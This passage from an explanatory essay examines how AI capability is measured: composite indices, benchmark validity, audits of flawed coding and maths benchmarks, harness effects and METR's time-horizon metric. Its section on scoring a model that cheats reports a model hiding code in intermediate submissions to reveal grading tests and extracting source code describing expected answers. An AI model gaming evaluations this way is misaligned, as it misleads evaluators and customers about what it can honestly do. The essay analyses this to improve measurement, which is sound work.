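| Attack helicopters | 39 | 53 | 109 | 5,762 |
| Five other categories | | | | 47,151 |

The division's total is about 122,700 points. An M1 Abrams tank scores 1.31, so it adds about 123 points, as much as 31 rifles. A division that traded all its rifles and machine guns for 82 more Abrams tanks would have the same total, but it would struggle to search a building or hold a wood. Adding the scores assumes that weapons can replace one another at a fixed rate, when in practice they often depend on one another.

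Andrew Marshall's Office of Net Assessment relied on this index when it found that the Warsaw Pact's advantage over NATO was growing. The ratio left out air forces, and by the late 1970s both sides believed NATO had a substantial lead in tactical air power.

It was also unclear what such a ratio could predict. Robert McQuie examined 571 battles, most of them fought between 1600 and 1973. Defenders won 36% of the time when attackers outnumbered them by about 3.5 or 4 to 1, and only 45% when they had the larger force themselves. McQuie apparently counted troops, not weighted weapons, so this is indirect evidence about the Army's index. It may also understate how much numbers matter, since a commander who attacks a larger force usually has some other advantage, such as surprise.

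Marshall wrote in 1986 that such scores were useful for following long-term trends but failed to predict the outcomes of military operations. E. B. Vandiver, then director of the agency that had built the index, was harsher in 1992. He wrote that the scores had no precise definition, so nobody knew what they meant and users could give them any meaning they liked. He thought the Soviet equivalents were better because they stated rates of exchange, such as one tank for four or five artillery pieces, which an officer could dispute.

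### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index whose weights come mostly from a statistical fit instead of a panel. The problem it addresses is that few models take the same tests. A benchmark that separated models in 2022 may be too easy for those of 2026, while an old model would score zero on a current one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale:

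score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is again the S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The slope α, which varies by benchmark, determines how quickly scores increase as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If C is half a unit higher than D, the model scores about 82% on a benchmark with a slope of 3 and about 62% on one with a slope of 1.

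Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. A computer adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the curves came as close as possible to the scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the fit unchanged, so the team set one benchmark, WinoGrande, to a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 comes out at 1.60, o1-mini at 2.16 and GPT-5 at 2.65, which puts o1-mini about halfway between the other two. (The published index uses different units.)

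The single number fits many results well. On average, it accounts for 81% of the variation in benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% in those with more than 25. These figures measure how closely the curves match the scores used to draw them, which is an easier test than predicting new scores. A better test used time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a stated probability. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between the single number and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. One of those benchmarks, FrontierMath, reached 97%, but with only about ten models.

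The formula also discards information about what each model is good at. As long as the slopes are positive, a model with a higher C has a higher predicted score on every benchmark. If two benchmarks rank a pair of models in opposite orders, the formula therefore has to treat the discrepancy as error. Some of these errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The index doesn't show these strengths and weaknesses, which would matter to someone buying a model to write software.

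Researchers must still choose which benchmarks to include in the fit. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. The index doesn't include price or speed.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

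Artificial Analysis chooses its weights directly. In version 5.0.1, knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each have 25% of the weight, and the four categories contain nine evaluations in total. The weights imply rates of exchange, much like those in the Soviet scores. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, accuracy has 10% of the total weight and avoiding hallucinations (made-up answers) has 5%, so a one-point gain in accuracy makes up for a two-point rise in the hallucination rate. That might suit someone looking for ideas, but a lawyer checking citations would probably want a very different rate.

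Artificial Analysis changes the components of its Intelligence Index as models improve. This is reasonable, because a test that every leading model passes no longer separates them, but it also changes the scores of models that have stayed the same. Version 4.0 averaged ten benchmarks, three of them new (*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*). On 7 June 2026, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index*, a copy of the company's ranking, listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.4. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1, which upgraded three evaluations, removed one and gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. By 17 July, the same model scored 56.

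The revision also changed the results for the field as a whole. In the June copy, eight companies had a model above 50. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six companies had one, "up from two in early June". The two counts for early June, eight and two, can both be right only if the July article applied the new version's scores to the older models. A reader who compared the June table with the July count would see a fall from eight to six, while Artificial Analysis reported a rise from two to six.

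The models also lost different amounts. Opus 4.8 lost about five points. Google's and Alibaba's best models both scored about 57 in June. Only two companies stayed above 50, and Anthropic was one of them, so at least one of the Google and Alibaba models must have lost more than six points.

Smaller revisions change the results less. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 in August, with new AI models as graders and an update to one benchmark. Scores rose slightly, and the rankings stayed largely the same.

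Version 5 followed in late October 2026 and replaced much of the index. Of the three evaluations the company had upgraded in June, the index kept only Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, and it now uses a newer edition. Sebastian Raschka, who maintains a gallery of language models, stores the totals from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields and marks a model "N/A" if it has no version 5.0 total. This prevents readers from mistaking a change in the index for a change in a model.

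National statistics have the same problem. Watts notes that the estimate of Nigeria's gross domestic product for 2013 rose by 89% when statisticians replaced 1990 sector weights with 2010 weights, which gave more importance to industries such as mobile telephony and film. The new figure probably described the economy better, but nobody should have read the difference as growth. An index with changing components can still show progress over time if the publisher rescores older models on each new version.

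### The argument from a general factor

Defenders of composite indices can reply that the choice of weights matters little because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. If every benchmark measured the same general ability and differed only in scale, any positive weights would produce the same ranking. Arrow's theorem would not be a problem either, because the models would rank in the same order on every benchmark.

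There is good evidence for such a factor. The Epoch index fits most benchmarks fairly well with one number per model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a similar result for 16 AI systems. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation among the systems. This combination, called the first component, accounted for 67.1% of the variation across benchmarks.

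Across individual tasks, however, the first component accounted for only 32.0%. Part of the drop is probably due to luck, because a single task gives a much noisier result than an average over many. But some of it seems to reflect more specific skills. For 37 of 54 benchmarks, the researchers predicted hidden task results better from tasks in the same benchmark than from tasks in other benchmarks. For the other 17, tasks from other benchmarks worked better, which suggests that benchmarks share some skills.

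The data behind the Epoch index also contain evidence of a second factor. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that two components explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first roughly matches their capability score. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. Companies decide what to train their models for, so the correlations among benchmarks could weaken if more companies specialized.

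Benchmarks that correlate strongly across all models can also correlate only weakly among the few that a buyer is considering. Suppose each score is the sum of the model's general ability and a separate skill specific to that benchmark. Let g be the standard deviation of general ability among the models, and s that of each separate skill. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then g²/(g² + s²). If g is 10 points in a collection of old and new models and s is 5, the correlation is 0.8. Among the leading models, general ability might vary by only 2 points, and if s is still 5, the correlation falls to about 0.14. An index that tracks several years of progress well could therefore be a poor guide for choosing among this month's best models.

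The argument is even weaker for an index that mixes capability with other qualities. The cycles in HELM MMLU arose when Gordienko and colleagues combined accuracy with measures of efficiency, and Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had improved much faster than reliability. In the invented insurance example, model A might beat model B on every capability test, but an office that pays claims automatically would still be right to buy B because B makes fewer harmful errors.

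## Whether a score measures what its name says

Averaging or ranking scores makes sense only if each score means roughly what people think it means. Suppose the insurance company's staff write 1,000 neatly typed test claims, and model A handles 90% of them correctly. If real customers send photographs of handwritten forms, the 90% score is a poor guide to how well A will handle their claims.

### Validity and reliability

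Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property that its name claims. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to psychologists, who needed to judge tests of things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated. The typed claims might make a very reliable test, on which A scores between 89% and 91% every time, but repeating it would not reveal that the company had tested the wrong kind of claim.

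A test with low reliability can't be very valid either, because random variation in its scores doesn't reflect the ability being tested. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions, few enough for this to matter. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and settings. A model that answers 77% correctly has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about three points, so luck alone could easily produce that range. Epoch found no statistically significant difference between the settings. More questions would narrow the range, but they wouldn't make the test valid if they didn't test the intended ability.

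### From coding ability to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from political science that separates four levels of measurement. The background concept is everything people mean by a term. The systematized concept is an explicit definition. The instruments are the tasks, graders and scoring rules, and the measurements are the resulting numbers. Their example is text that demeans social groups. A researcher might define it by certain patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, and then hear from a colleague that the definition misses common slurs.

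The same levels apply to coding ability. People use the term for designing new programs, finding out what a client needs, fixing faults, and writing code that others can maintain. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented that benchmark as a test of whether models can solve real software issues. In effect, this defines coding ability as taking a report of a problem in an existing program and changing the code so that the problem goes away and nothing else breaks. The definition leaves out designing new programs and finding out what clients need. That matters little to a company that wants bugs fixed, but OpenAI also used software tasks of this kind to judge how autonomously a model could act, which is a much broader property.

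The next step is to turn the definition into tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500, all from 12 open-source Python projects, so it doesn't cover other languages or private code. The model sees the issue report and the code but not the tests that will grade its work. Some of these tests fail before the repair and should pass afterwards, while others check that existing functions still work. The benchmark counts a problem as solved if the change passes these tests. A correct repair can fail if the tests expect something more specific than the report describes, and a clumsy repair that no maintainer would accept can pass.

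Finally, evaluators don't all run the same tasks from a benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch used 484 because some tasks would not run reliably on its machines. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could be anything from about 72% to 76% on all 500, depending on how the model would have done on the other 23.

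Wallach, Desai and colleagues observed in an earlier version of their paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), that machine-learning researchers often seem to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. This makes disagreements hard to settle. One person may reject SWE-bench Verified because its tests are faulty, and another because fixing bugs isn't what they mean by coding ability. Better tests would satisfy only the first. The second person objects to the definition, which users or policymakers can discuss without knowing how the grading software works.

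If a coding benchmark is valid, its scores should agree with scores on other coding tests (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of something else, such as factual recall (discriminant validity). Its scores should also predict how much useful work programmers get from the model (predictive validity). Discriminant validity is hard to show because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. Scores on a coding test might therefore correlate strongly with success at real programming and almost as strongly with success at trivia. Wallach and colleagues also warn that evidence of an instrument's validity in one context doesn't automatically carry over to another.

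### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark makers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to narrow these to 522. Then 29 experts read these, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

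Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimated uncertainty when comparing results. Without these, a reader couldn't tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance. About 78% defined the property they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and just over half of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

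The review's percentages are approximate, especially for matters of judgement such as whether a definition is contested, because its coding was not very reliable. Two reviewers coded the same article in 46 cases, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems.

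| Recommendation | Applied to GSM8K (Bean and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| Define the property | Its makers wanted to test informal reasoning, but the problems also require reading comprehension, which needs separate assessment |
| Measure only that property | Let models answer with a formula, so that slips in arithmetic don't hide sound reasoning |
| Use representative tasks | Add reworded versions of the questions |
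| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The makers wrote the problems from scratch |
| Prepare for contamination (test material in the training data) | Keep some questions hidden, since models did much worse on new questions of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | The makers reported repeated runs with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | The makers did not do this |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Explain how school problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

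GSM8K has been judged a generally valid test of school mathematics, but citing it as a measure of logical reasoning is a broader claim that needs more evidence.

### Audits of three benchmarks

A benchmark can be clearly defined and still contain many faulty tasks. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove such tasks from an older benchmark. The company had three software engineers check each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many faults remained.

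OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests checked for details that the task didn't require. For example, one task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code, and its tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. A working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. The remaining seven had other flaws.

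The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because nobody audited the other 362. Auditing problems that a model fails is also unlikely to reveal tests that are too lenient.

OpenAI also found contamination. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and each could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter that the hidden tests required. There is no reason to expect the points a model gains from memory to offset those it loses to strict tests.

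OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as potentially broken, and only those 286 received a full review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks), while a separate group of software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes the two figures as about 30%.

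Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the 731 public tasks, or 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The tests could have been too lenient, or the model could have guessed an unstated requirement or already seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

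OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so an outside check is valuable. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, classes 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is narrower than "broken", which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. Excluding tasks whose main problem was lenient testing lowers OpenAI's figures to about 23% to 25%, close to the top of the audit's range.

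Mathematics benchmarks can be flawed too. FrontierMath consists of problems that typically take a specialist hours to solve. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that an update had addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The errors affected 38% of the 50 hardest problems and about 43% of the rest.

| Benchmark | Headline figure | What it is a percentage of | Flawed share of the whole set |
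|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 59.4% | 138 problems that o3 often failed | at least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) | about 30% | all 731 tasks, of which reviewers examined 286 | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | 42% | all 350 original problems | 42% |

SWE-bench Verified is the best of the three when judged by known flaws in the whole set, though much of it remains unaudited. It looks like the worst if only the headline figures are compared.

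### The harness is part of the test

A score measures a model and its harness together. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The gap between the harnesses also varied with the amount of reasoning. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, but at the "low" setting it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. No fixed correction can therefore convert one harness's scores into the other's.

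ARC Prize designed the games to test how well an AI system explores, works out how its surroundings behave, sets goals and plans. The Standard harness also tests whether a model writes itself good notes. In OpenAI's earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI concluded that much of Sol's confusion came from the harness, and recommends testing models with the settings people use in practice. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. They disagree about whether relying on only those notes is part of the ability being tested. Neither has made a measurement error, and more runs of either harness won't resolve the disagreement.

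Harness effects occur across companies and beyond puzzle games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 with the vendor's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Because the vendor was testing its own product, its result deserves more caution than ARC Prize's figures. Epoch AI found that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from China.

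The company that hosts an open model can also affect its score. Epoch tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers. Some providers refused requests when traffic was heavy, cut answers short, or allowed less text than they advertised. One ignored the setting for how hard the model should reason, so performance was the same at all three levels. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally avoids, so the differences between providers are larger than they would be in its published results. But a customer of an unreliable provider would experience the same failures.

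Simple tests that ask for one answer to each question give more consistent scores when different groups run them. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that companies reported for their leading models with its own results and found no significant differences.

### When rankings hold up

Moritz Hardt, who worked with Guanhua Zhang on the instability of combined benchmarks, partly defends benchmarks, arguing that the order of the models can be right even when their scores are not. He doesn't deny the charges he sets out in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), that researchers overfit to tests and that results often fail to transfer to the real world. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

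The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images that dominated computer vision research in the 2010s. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how researchers used noisy web data to build ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. When they trained the period's main model designs on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. However, accuracy doesn't carry over between datasets, even similar ones.

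Impossible tasks can lower every model's score without changing the ranking. Suppose 16% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible. If model X solves 90% of the sound tasks and model Y solves 85%, they score 75.6% and 71.4%. Both scores are far too low, but X is still ahead. This seems to have happened with FrontierMath. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), scores rose across the board after the correction and the rankings stayed broadly the same.

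The ranking is reliable only if the flaw affects the models equally. If Y has memorized the answers to half of the impossible tasks, it gains eight points, reaches 79.4% and overtakes X. Such a change in ranking becomes more likely as models improve, because once every leading model solves nearly all the sound tasks, first place depends on the flawed ones.

Language models also differ from the designs in the ImageNot experiment because each AI company chooses its own training data, whereas researchers trained those designs on the same data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of mathematical word problems. The rankings disagreed when the models took the tests directly, but became much more alike once every model had practised on each test before taking it. This supports Hardt's view that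 a stable order exists, but published leaderboards usually rank models without such practice.

Other studies show how much rankings can change. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) tests models that turn text into numbers for uses such as search. It altered the wording, length or language of English test items and compared the new rankings with the old, finding an average Kendall's τ of 0.555. This statistic is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order, so about 22% of pairs swapped places. Repeating the same kind of alteration gave more consistent rankings, so chance wasn't the main cause. *HardMTBench* (2026) compares 22 translation systems on general and specialist texts. The two rankings were similar overall, with a correlation of 0.88 on one measure of quality, but differed most visibly among mid-ranked systems, where buyers may face the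 closest choices.

Neighbouring places on a leaderboard may also be ties, which a leaderboard that prints only the order doesn't show. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, ranks 39 models. On its question-answering task, 16 of them were statistically indistinguishable from the top one, and only about 5% of neighbouring pairs had clearly different scores. On summarization, no other model tied with the top one.

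A ranking is enough for someone who must pick one option and already knows that any of the leading ones would be acceptable. A researcher deciding which of two model designs to develop needs only the order. A company buying a coding assistant also needs only the order if the candidates cost about the same, the test resembles the company's own work and harness, and the gap in scores is larger than chance would produce.

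A government that wants to know whether any model is dangerous needs each model's absolute level, not just its rank, because the safest model on a list may still be too dangerous to release. Forecasters and anyone comparing models with people also need the absolute level.

A buyer who weighs one quality against another also needs to know how much the systems differ on each. In the insurance example, A was worth more than B if a harmful error cost less than $50. Suppose the test had missed half of the harmful errors, so that A really makes ten per 1,000 tasks and B makes two. A still leads on accuracy, and B still leads on cost and harmful errors. But A is now worth more only if an error costs less than $25, so an office that puts the cost at $40 should buy B instead of A.

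## The time horizon as a single measure of autonomy

Forecasters also need a measure that works for both very weak and very strong models. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the time horizon, which rates models by how long the tasks they complete would take a skilled person. METR's chart of it became one of the best known in AI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, and people often share it as a sign that models may soon replace many knowledge workers. That conclusion treats the time horizon as a measure of general autonomy, meaning how much work of any kind a system can do without help, but METR's data come mostly from software tasks.

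### From timed tasks to one number

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR explains that it chose task length because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake would finish about 80% of 22-step tasks but only about 50% of 69-step tasks.

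*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster takes eight hours.

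The team then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average and made over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times.

Each model attempted each task about eight times, and the team converted every result to a pass or a fail. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

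p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch index. A computer adjusts h and β until the curve matches the model's successes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The main difference from Epoch's formula is that a task's difficulty is based on human working time instead of the models' scores.

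### The 80% horizon

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. Solving the formula for t gives t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

On the original tasks, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures imply a β of about 0.58 (with natural logarithms), which determines the rest of the curve.

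| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 (calculated from METR's two figures) |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

A writer could therefore report that Opus 4.5 does half a day's skilled work or half an hour's, depending on the reliability chosen. The choice can also change how models rank. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but for Opus 4.5 the gap is nearly elevenfold. A hypothetical rival with a 50% horizon of two and a half hours and a fivefold gap would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, so it would rank below Opus 4.5 at 50% reliability but above it at 80%.

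The 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because it is read from a fitted curve with only two adjustable numbers. If a model improves on very long tasks, the curve may flatten and the 80% horizon may fall, even though the model is no worse at short tasks. METR says it cannot measure a 99% horizon with the current tasks. That would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length band, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99% and every 99% horizon would be zero.

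A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't help a company tell in advance which tasks are in the first group and could be safely delegated.

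### How the choice of tasks and curve moves the number

In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The expansion raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. METR had human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others.

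Time horizon estimates also depend on the statistical method. In March, METR (2026) explained that its fitting procedure had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too flat. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

In the same analysis, the corrected method gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but this fell to about nine hours when the analyst changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve. A flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to show whether that is right. A measure shouldn't give a lower score to a strictly better record, but the 50% horizon does so here, at the edge of the suite. The 80% horizon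 rose, as it should, almost doubling to over two hours.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, March 2026) | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only the private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Using only the private tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The adjustment for errors is very uncertain. METR's analyst estimates that 80% of the times recorded for individual people are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than their labels, because the highest values in noisy data are often overestimates.

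The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems whose descriptions are public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just good at this type of problem. *How to game the METR plot* had already pointed out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 were, and that a company could raise its score by training on their published topics. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this. But a genuine improvement on four tasks can also change the headline time horizon by hours, so small differences between leading models are nearly meaningless.

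METR reports this uncertainty openly. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.5 on the original suite ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and most of the alternative methods it tried for Opus 4.6 gave results inside the published interval. The analyst considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistical method.

### Scoring a model that cheats

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

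METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them left no data for several informative long tasks and gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

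Whether to count cheating as a failure or a success depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Counting it as a failure makes sense for a customer who needs the work done within the rules, since a forbidden shortcut is useless to them. But the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case scoring a failure underestimates its ability. Counting every cheat as a success overestimates honest ability, though a security evaluator would want to know that a model can find holes in a test environment.

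METR said it did "not consider any of these numbers" a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It used OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgment may well have been right, but the time horizon could not have supported it, because its three values range from about a day and a half of work to several weeks. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

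### What the measure does well

A manager who has never heard of METR can understand "tasks that take a skilled person two hours", but a score of 150 on the Epoch index means little without an explanation. Measuring tasks by how long they take people also puts very different models on one scale. Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of about two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025).

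*How to game the METR plot* suggests that the horizon may add little information beyond accuracy on the tasks. METR's March analysis partly supports this. Of the curves METR tried, the one that best predicted results on unseen tasks used the same slope for every model. With a common slope, ranking models by horizon gives the same order as ranking them by weighted accuracy on the same tasks. The times humans take on the tasks would then add nothing to the ranking, but they would still give the horizon its unit and allow comparisons over many years.

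Growth rates are more trustworthy than individual horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the time between doublings would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated one doubling every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with an interval from 166 to 240 days. The January revision gave these estimates:

| Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
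|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with original results for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The period used to estimate the growth rate affects the forecast more than the task revision does. On the revised tasks, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of human work, would take five more doublings, or about 2.7 years at the rate since 2019 and 1.2 years at the rate since 2024. Both forecasts assume that the trend continues.

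Errors in task length don't cancel if they affect only the long tasks. Suppose the true horizon grows from one hour to four in a year, which is two doublings, but METR estimates the longer tasks to be twice as long as they are. The measured horizon then grows from one hour to eight, and the doubling time appears to be four months instead of six. METR's January note on the limits of the measure credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the point that such errors could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

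Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to describing AI progress as exponential. Saying that AI ability is growing exponentially requires a scale on which each extra unit represents the same improvement, as a degree does for temperature, and he argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Going from one hour to two and going from eight to sixteen are equal steps on METR's chart, but nobody has shown that they are equal gains in ability. His objection undermines statements such as "AI is twice as capable as it was four months ago", though not the narrower claim that the length of software tasks models complete has doubled many times.

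Unlike a percentage, the time horizon has no maximum, so METR can extend the scale by adding longer tasks. But writing these tasks and paying people to attempt them is expensive. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of the METR paper said the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. By February 2026, METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". In May, it added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

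### From software tasks to general autonomy

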